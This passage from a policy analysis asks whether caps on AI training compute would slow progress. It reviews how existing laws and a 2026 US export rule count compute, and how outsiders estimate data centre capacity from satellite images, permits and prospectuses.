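The simple model assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate with or without a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested part of this assumption by estimating how much compute past innovations had needed. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he added up the operations used in all its experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

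He then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Nine needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of these took a lot of hardware.

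Barnett's limits are much stricter than a cap on single runs. They restrict a researcher's or company's total compute over a given period, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, or all the hardware it may use. The experiments behind the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would have allowed a single run 2.5 million times that size.

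The compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed a negligible amount. Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued, still a hundredth of 10²⁶.

Published papers leave out failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale may have used far more compute than the original work. Barnett also had no data on the closed laboratories' own innovations or on training after pretraining. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and his counts don't account for that. The evidence is fairly good that a run cap would not affect most early research, and weaker on whether laboratories could confirm that a method works in a frontier model without a run above the cap.

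Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. If a few innovations produced most of the gains, the share that fits under a cap is a poor measure of how much progress the cap allows.

### Gains that grow with the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few innovations produced most of the efficiency gains, and that those gains depended on scale. They started with a small modern Transformer and changed its components one at a time to see how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, together made a 7.9× difference. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap.

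Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of performance and 29× at a higher level, which took more compute to reach. Extrapolating the curves gave an advantage of about 77× at the scale of 2017's models and 352× at 2023's scale, even for an early version of the Transformer.

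The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Both reduce their error towards a floor as compute rises. If the error above that floor falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α, then

compute saved by the new design ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

If β were a quarter larger than α, for example, a thousandfold increase in run size would increase the saving 5.6-fold, even if no one invented anything new.

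A second gain of this kind came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Together, the two gains account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their total of 3,360× is still smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

A run cap would stop this source of improvement, because the laboratory's runs could no longer grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the Gundlach figures to calculate the difference. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold had runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time lengthens from about seven months to about thirteen, and the pace under a freeze drops from 42% of the uncapped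 rate to 23%. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that governments would have less need to restrict research as well.

This is the best argument for run caps in the research literature, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues projected the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. They did not test data quality or reinforcement learning. Ho's essay for Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, estimates a gain of about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. That is well below most estimates, but it excludes gains from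 better data, which may be the largest contributor.

Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models may succeed too rarely. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no measurement that relates the gain to the number of operations.

The findings of Barnett and Gundlach are compatible. A cap would barely have hindered the invention of the Transformer but would have prevented most of its later benefit. A cap might also lead laboratories to abandon some useful methods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, which a capped laboratory could not run.

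### Moving the chips to experiments

A capped laboratory can give its researchers the chips it would have used for a larger run. The benefit is limited, because the cap frees only the compute that final runs would have taken. Final runs took an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so moving that share to experiments would increase the compute for them by about 11%. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of research compute, so research would be about 5% faster. An efficiency gain of 3× a year would become about 3.2×, and the pace under a freeze would rise from 41% to 43%.

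If final runs took half of research compute, redirecting all of that compute would raise the pace to 57% of what it would be without a cap. Final runs would have had to take more than four fifths of research compute for redirection to cancel the slowdown entirely. Redirecting chips therefore reduces the effect of a cap but is unlikely to cancel it, provided that larger runs contributed as much as the simple model assumes.

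The square root is only an assumption. More compute speeds up research a lot if it can replace researchers' time, and much less if each experiment needs a person to design and interpret it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour replace each other, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much companies increased compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in relative prices. If it is above 1, compute and labour can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research.

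Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Then they allowed for the fact that useful experiments may need to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Instead of raw compute, they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford:

near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute

The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

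The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's accounts implies that experiments took far more compute than final runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other colleagues, calls the results inconclusive.

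In the second version, a run cap would relieve the shortage of experiments. If research compute triples every year and training runs stay the same size, the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run also triples every year. Without a cap, the runs grow too and use up much of the increase. With a cap, the number of researchers would become the main constraint. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Neither version therefore gives a reason to expect that a run cap would slow research by leaving it short of compute. A limit on total research compute could slow research this way, especially if the second version is right.

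### Other ways to improve a model

A laboratory can also make its models more capable without a larger single run. Regulators could restrict some of the ways to do this by using a cumulative count of the operations across all stages of a model's development.

| Route | Would a cumulative count catch it? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Yes, if all stages count |
| Further training or enlargement of an existing model | Yes, if the earlier model's compute carries over |
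| Synthetic data | Only if the compute that generated the data counts |
| Distillation from a larger model | Only if the larger model's training counts |
| More inference per answer | No |
| AI agents doing research | No |

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to include in a cap. Unless the cap counts all the compute used to train a model, a company could pretrain the model up to the cap, then train it further in a separate job of the same size. *Beyond Training* describes similar ways around a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

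Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example discussed in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. A regulator who counts only the student's own training would miss almost all the compute behind it. But if the regulator adds the teacher's full compute to each student's total, even a tiny student of a model near the cap could be illegal. If the regulator divides the teacher's compute among its students, a company could lower each student's total by training more of them. Synthetic data raises the same problem when one model generates material for many others. Distillation is more of a threat to a cap that covers only some developers, because a cap that applies to every laboratory also limits the teachers.

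Inference doesn't count toward a training run's compute total. A model can do better by producing many answers and choosing the best, or by reasoning longer about one. *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but takes only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute for each answer. The developer then pays for the extra compute every time somebody uses the capability, which may be too expensive for a billion users but affordable for a few thousand of the company's own researchers.

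AI agents that do research could weaken a cap the most. *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A capped laboratory could therefore use its growing stock of chips to run many copies of its best permitted model and have them work on improving its methods. Rules on human researchers, such as regular interviews about their work, would do little to stop this.

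Cunningham and colleagues calculated when such a loop would become self-sustaining, so that progress would accelerate even with no growth in training compute or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) adds roughly 6.5 points. Efficiency has grown about as fast as the research effort behind it, so for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimated the actual gain at around 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers.

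The loop is not yet self-sustaining on this estimate, but the 9% figure is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. Above 15%, efficiency gains would accelerate even while the size of training runs stayed fixed, and the percentages in the earlier table would soon be too low. Their calculation also holds the rest of the laboratory's compute constant, whereas a run cap would let it grow.

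Human work could still limit the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a maximum for research capacity when compute is unlimited but AI can do only part of the work:

maximum capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is one half, automating half the tasks can at most quadruple capacity, however many chips the laboratory has, and automating 90% can multiply it by at most 100. The limit set by human researchers therefore loosens quickly as AI automates more tasks. A cap on single runs would slow that automation only if automating the remaining tasks required larger training runs.

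### What happens when the cap ends

The overhang argument against run caps is that companies would keep buying chips while the cap was in force. When the cap ended, they could start a run far larger than any before it, and capabilities that would have arrived gradually would arrive all at once. It is plausible that companies would keep buying, since customer demand alone would justify more chips. Epoch AI found that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, slightly less than the threefold growth in OpenAI's spending.

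With the growth rates from the first example, a cap that froze the size of runs for two years would prevent them from growing 25-fold. The laboratory's fleet, growing 2.6- to 3-fold a year, would meanwhile become seven to nine times larger, so to catch up fully after the cap, the laboratory would need to give the new run about three or four times its former share of the fleet. This looks feasible if the former share was only a few per cent of the fleet's yearly capacity, as in the earlier example of OpenAI.

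Suppose preparing and training the new model takes six months. The model would then deliver about 14 months of progress at the old pace in a single step (log 25 divided by log 15, in years). Even so, capabilities originally due one year after the cap began would arrive about a year and a half later than without the cap, and those due after two years would arrive six months later.

The reply to the overhang argument is that the delay is still useful, because safety researchers could use it to study existing models and governments could use it to write rules or prepare for misuse. A later jump in capability would not undo that work, but it would give people less experience with intermediate models, in which a dangerous tendency might first appear in a mild form. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends largely on how people use the time. The overhang argument is strongest against a long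 cap that ends abruptly, and it does not by itself show that a cap would make any capability arrive sooner.

The size of the jump after a cap ends depends on how long the cap lasted, how quickly fleets grew, how much of a fleet one run can use, and what methods developers discovered under the cap. In a hypothetical example from Forethought, an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three today could cut it by a factor of 100 if developers discovered it later, when they could use it in much larger runs. If many methods work this way, the first large run after a cap could bring a bigger improvement than its additional operations alone would produce.

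Practical difficulties would make the jump smaller. A laboratory that had never trained a model at the new scale would have to guess the right settings from smaller runs. Developers have guessed wrong before, when they extrapolated from models that were too small and misjudged the division of compute between model size and data that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Epoch AI notes that developers therefore benefit from scaling up in steps. A government could also require steps. If it doubled the cap every three months, a 25-fold increase would take about 14 months.

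A limit on chip supply would leave less of an overhang, because companies would not have the extra chips waiting when the limit ended. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five.

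## Legal texts: what existing thresholds count

No law discussed here caps the size of a training run. A developer that crosses an existing threshold must report, test or publish. The definitions of these thresholds still matter for slowing AI development, because a legislature that wanted a stricter rule would probably start from them. The EU and the American states count the operations that go into one model. A revoked US executive order also set a threshold for the speed of a cluster, and a US export rule from November 2026 counts the chips that a data centre makes available to certain foreign customers. Only the export rule can keep a company from starting a run, and it mainly targets Chinese companies.

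### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. A company therefore can't pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, and treat these as two runs below the threshold.

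However, the compute total is counted for each model, not for the company as a whole. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as starting with its large pretraining run and including the developer's later work on it. On the most natural reading, small experiments before that run don't count, even if they determined the model's design. An abandoned run has its own total, which doesn't count toward the next model's unless the company reuses the run's parameters or output. Running the finished model for customers doesn't count either.

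Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This exempts the many businesses that fine-tune a model for their own purposes.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Act's drafters expected notice before training ended, since companies reserve compute long in advance. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but doesn't need permission to train.

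The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. Such an order could delay a release in Europe, but the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to restraining development. Companies that sign it commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In principle this could stop a training run, but the company itself makes the judgement. *Beyond Training* cites the scholar Carey's related objection that the Act leaves private companies to define the risks that matter most. It also cites Pistillo, who finds that, with narrow exceptions, the Act applies to AI systems a company uses only internally.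 Nobody has worked out in detail what the duties would mean for running such a system.

### State laws and the 2023 executive order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or experiments. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so a large run counts even if the company later discards the model.

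Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. A company could breach its own published framework by releasing a model too early, so the law gives some force to voluntary promises. It does not let the state forbid a training run.

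New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. It covered some distilled models too, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test and removed the prohibition, which brought the Act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

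President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set thresholds in total operations for models and in operations per second for computing clusters. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Their reports had to cover planned and ongoing training, how they protected the model, and the results of safety tests. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.

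The cluster test covered only machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. An owner of 150,000 H100s could therefore have avoided reporting under this test by putting 75,000 in each of two data centres. The order required reports but not permission, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order nonetheless showed that a government could administer compute-based reporting, although nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a company had a reason to cheat.

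### A rule that counts chips

The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends export controls on advanced chips to some of the computing power that foreign data centres rent out. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

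The Federal Register text requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP.

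A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The National Law Review therefore puts the threshold at 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has rescinded, would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

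TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips or what for. Just under 758 H100s at 30% utilisation perform about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run would take about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold and about 14 years to reach California's. Experiments, abandoned runs, synthetic data and inference all need the same chips, so the rule restricts them equally. The exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

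The rule adds up the access that all covered customers receive at one data centre or at several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if their operators network them to share resources and balance workloads across them. A digital link is enough, so the rule is not limited to a single data centre, as the 2023 order was.

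But the total is counted by data centre, not by customer. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold anywhere, if no other covered customer used those sites. It would struggle to train one large model this way but could run separate experiments. The Bureau closes part of this gap by interpreting an older control to require a licence when a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's compute.

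This rule can stop work, because the Bureau decides licence applications case by case and the supplier may not deliver the chips without a licence. Switching chips already abroad to a covered use also requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

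The Bureau's legal authority is less certain. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

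The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips inside the United States. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 2,300 times the threshold, but it needs no licence under this rule to train a model in the United States.

The differences in what each rule counts are easiest to compare side by side:

| Rule | Threshold | Experiments | Synthetic data | Fine-tuning | Inference |
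|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for one model | No | Yes | Yes | No, except to generate training data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations for one model | No | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| 2023 order, model test (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations for one model | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| 2023 order, cluster test (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | Counts capacity, not work done | Same | Same | Same |
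| 2026 export rule | 12 million TPP available to covered customers | Counts capacity, whatever the work | Same | Same | Same, except recommender systems |

### One laboratory's year under each rule

Suppose a laboratory runs 40 experiments of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, then trains its final model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The experiments total 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the whole programme totals 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 40,000 H100s in one data centre at 30% utilisation, the experiments would take about 195 days and the final run about 88, so both would fit within a year.

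| Rule | Amount that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nine times the threshold: notification, testing and the other duties |
| California and New York | 9 × 10²⁵ operations | Below the threshold: no duties arise from this model |
| 2023 order, model test | 9 × 10²⁵ operations | Below the threshold: no report |
| 2023 order, cluster test | 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second | Below the threshold: no report |
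| Export rule, American laboratory at home | None | No licence needed |
| Export rule, Chinese laboratory renting abroad | 633 million TPP | 53 times the threshold: licence needed before any of the work |

The experiments use 69% of the compute and take 195 days on the cluster, but they add nothing to the total under any of the model-based laws. Each one is half the EU's threshold, and a laboratory could run 400 of them without changing its legal position. If it spent eleven more days adding 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to the final model, the total would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP and California's law would apply.

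The laboratory's other models could change these results. If it used an experimental model to generate training data for the final one, the EU's total would include the compute for generating the data. The recital doesn't mention the compute that trained the experimental model. In California, a laboratory that had already trained a larger model would be a frontier developer anyway and would still have the law's general duties. It would not need a release report for the new model, which is too small to count as a frontier model.

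Counting the whole programme would put the laboratory above all three model thresholds. That alone would not slow the laboratory, because it would add paperwork and testing but no limit. Replacing California's reporting duties with a prohibition while keeping the definition would not slow it either, since the final model is still below 10²⁶. The laboratory would have to give up its extra reinforcement learning or get the same improvement from fewer operations.

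### Thresholds as a first filter

Training compute is a rough measure, but it may be good enough for the initial filter that Heim and Koessler have in mind. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also spares small companies. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million on H100s and one of 10²⁶ costs about $190 million, so a developer that crosses either threshold can probably afford safety tests. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to combine thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release.

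The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers thresholds shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her view, training compute has no stable relationship to risk because much depends on how people use a model after training. GPT-5, which had a smaller final training run, supports her point.

The EU's law partly addresses this objection by allowing exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. California's definition allows no such exceptions, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations remains outside it until the legislature changes the law.

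A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, models trained today with a tenth of the threshold's compute would have successors above the threshold in 20 months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

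However, it isn't obvious that the threshold should go up. Raising it keeps the law focused on a few leading developers, but as training becomes more efficient, models need less compute to reach a given ability, which is a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on whether the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models or every model with a given ability, since a single threshold can't do both for long.

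The case for thresholds as filters is fairly strong, since a filter can miss some models and still be useful, especially if regulators have other ways to find them. A rule meant to slow development has less room for error, because laboratories would have a strong reason to move their work into whatever the rule leaves out, where most of their research compute already goes.

### Regulating the company instead

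Legal duties could instead depend on the developer. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the companies that do the most frontier AI research, for example those whose research spending exceeds a set amount. Such a law could cover how a company tests, secures and internally uses all its models, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

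In the worked example, a spending test would count the 40 experiments as well as the final run. A threshold of $1 billion of research compute a year would also distinguish between the developers whose accounts are public, since in 2024 OpenAI spent well above that amount and MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, but it is a worse guide to what a laboratory is developing. A new company with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a frontier model and avoid California's stricter duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. A large retailer might have a hundred times that revenue and do no frontier research, so California applies its revenue test only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold.

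Research spending is also hard to measure, as the uncertainties in OpenAI's accounts show. To stay under the threshold, a company could classify more of its work as product development or move it to an affiliate. A laboratory that rents chips at $1.50 an hour can also buy twice as much computing with the same money as one that pays $3. A law could avoid this price problem by counting chip-hours instead of dollars.

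Company-based duties would bring experiments and internal use under supervision, which the model-based laws mostly fail to do. But they would not limit how much a company above the threshold could spend. Their main value for slowing development would be the records they produce, which regulators could use for a later limit on research compute.

### Who checks the numbers

All the model-based laws depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on those reports in the EU, the United States or Britain. It also points out that regulators can't confirm whether a developer has avoided a threshold through distillation or by dividing a run among jurisdictions. Its review doesn't cover the state laws, but California's law has no such check either. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, so it can question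 a developer's figure but can't measure the compute directly.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available independent evidence. They already show which chips a customer used and for how many hours, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such monitoring as ready to use. But one provider's records don't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere. For Anthropic, a regulator would need records from at least Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and would then have to work out which chip-hours went to which model.

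The export rule requires the seller of the chips to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This gives both companies a reason to keep records, though the records are the data centre's own account of its customers.

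Chips are also easier to count than operations. In the worked example, an inspector who knew that the laboratory had used 40,000 H100s for 88 days could tell that the cluster was 53 times the export rule's threshold. The inspector would also need to know the utilisation to tell whether the run had crossed California's threshold. At 30% utilisation the total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and at 34% it is 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

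## Satellite images, power records and inspections: tracking large data centres

To enforce a limit on a laboratory's compute, a regulator must know where the chips are, who controls them, who is using them and for what. Outside observers can locate very large data centres and estimate their capacity, and they usually know who owns the chips. They are often unsure which company is using the chips, and they can't tell an experiment from a customer's request, although an allocation limit depends most on knowing what the chips are used for.

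### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing power. The equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls this a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators and a substation, which help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

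Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find data centres by starting from company announcements, news reports and local permits, then looking for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of the backup generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. Grid operators also sometimes publish large new connections.

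Epoch AI then estimates the IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model estimates each cooling unit's capacity, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs include the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For one building with seven cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

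Most estimates are less certain than that. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts. Epoch AI's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, but it had tuned the model on those figures, so this was not an independent test. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

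Converting power to chips requires another formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was acquiring one quarter earlier.

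A wrong assumption about a data centre's chips can distort an estimate of its compute more than an error in its power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records a November revision to the estimates for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but a new estimate of the mix of chips cut the compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Among the largest American sites, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, has less power than the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana (824 megawatts against 1,037), but more compute (about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000). A regulator using only electricity records would have ranked the two sites in the wrong order by compute.

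### A worked example: Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good test case because the company has published some of its figures. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts.

In September 2025, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. They also showed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which were not yet fully connected but looked ready a month later. Epoch AI matched this stage to a statement in SpaceX's prospectus that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". By April 2026, a second cluster had added 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts. The prospectus described a further expansion of at least 220,000 processors and over 400 megawatts, and by mid-June the site had enough cooling and power for it.

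These stages add up to about 830 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone, so it adds 14% for the other computing equipment:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

Each of the site's 440,000 processors has the computing power of just over 2.5 H100s, so the site had the equivalent of about 1.11 million H100s.

The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, both within roughly 10% of the main estimate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of 676 to 1,324 megawatts, or 0.8 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents with the same chips. The error is probably smaller here because the chip counts come from a prospectus. But for the last expansion, the images showed only that the supporting equipment was in place,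 and Epoch AI inferred that the chips were running.

The site also grew by about a third between August and the end of November, to 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

All these figures describe capacity. Such sites typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data centre may not be devoted to one training run. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 as it stood in August could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half days. The images that Epoch AI used to date the site's construction were mostly months apart, so a training run of that size could begin and end between two of them.

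### How much of the total outsiders can see

Epoch AI's list covers 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute, so fleets spread over many sites are harder to track. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately, and that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. A regulator would need to develop some of that expertise itself.

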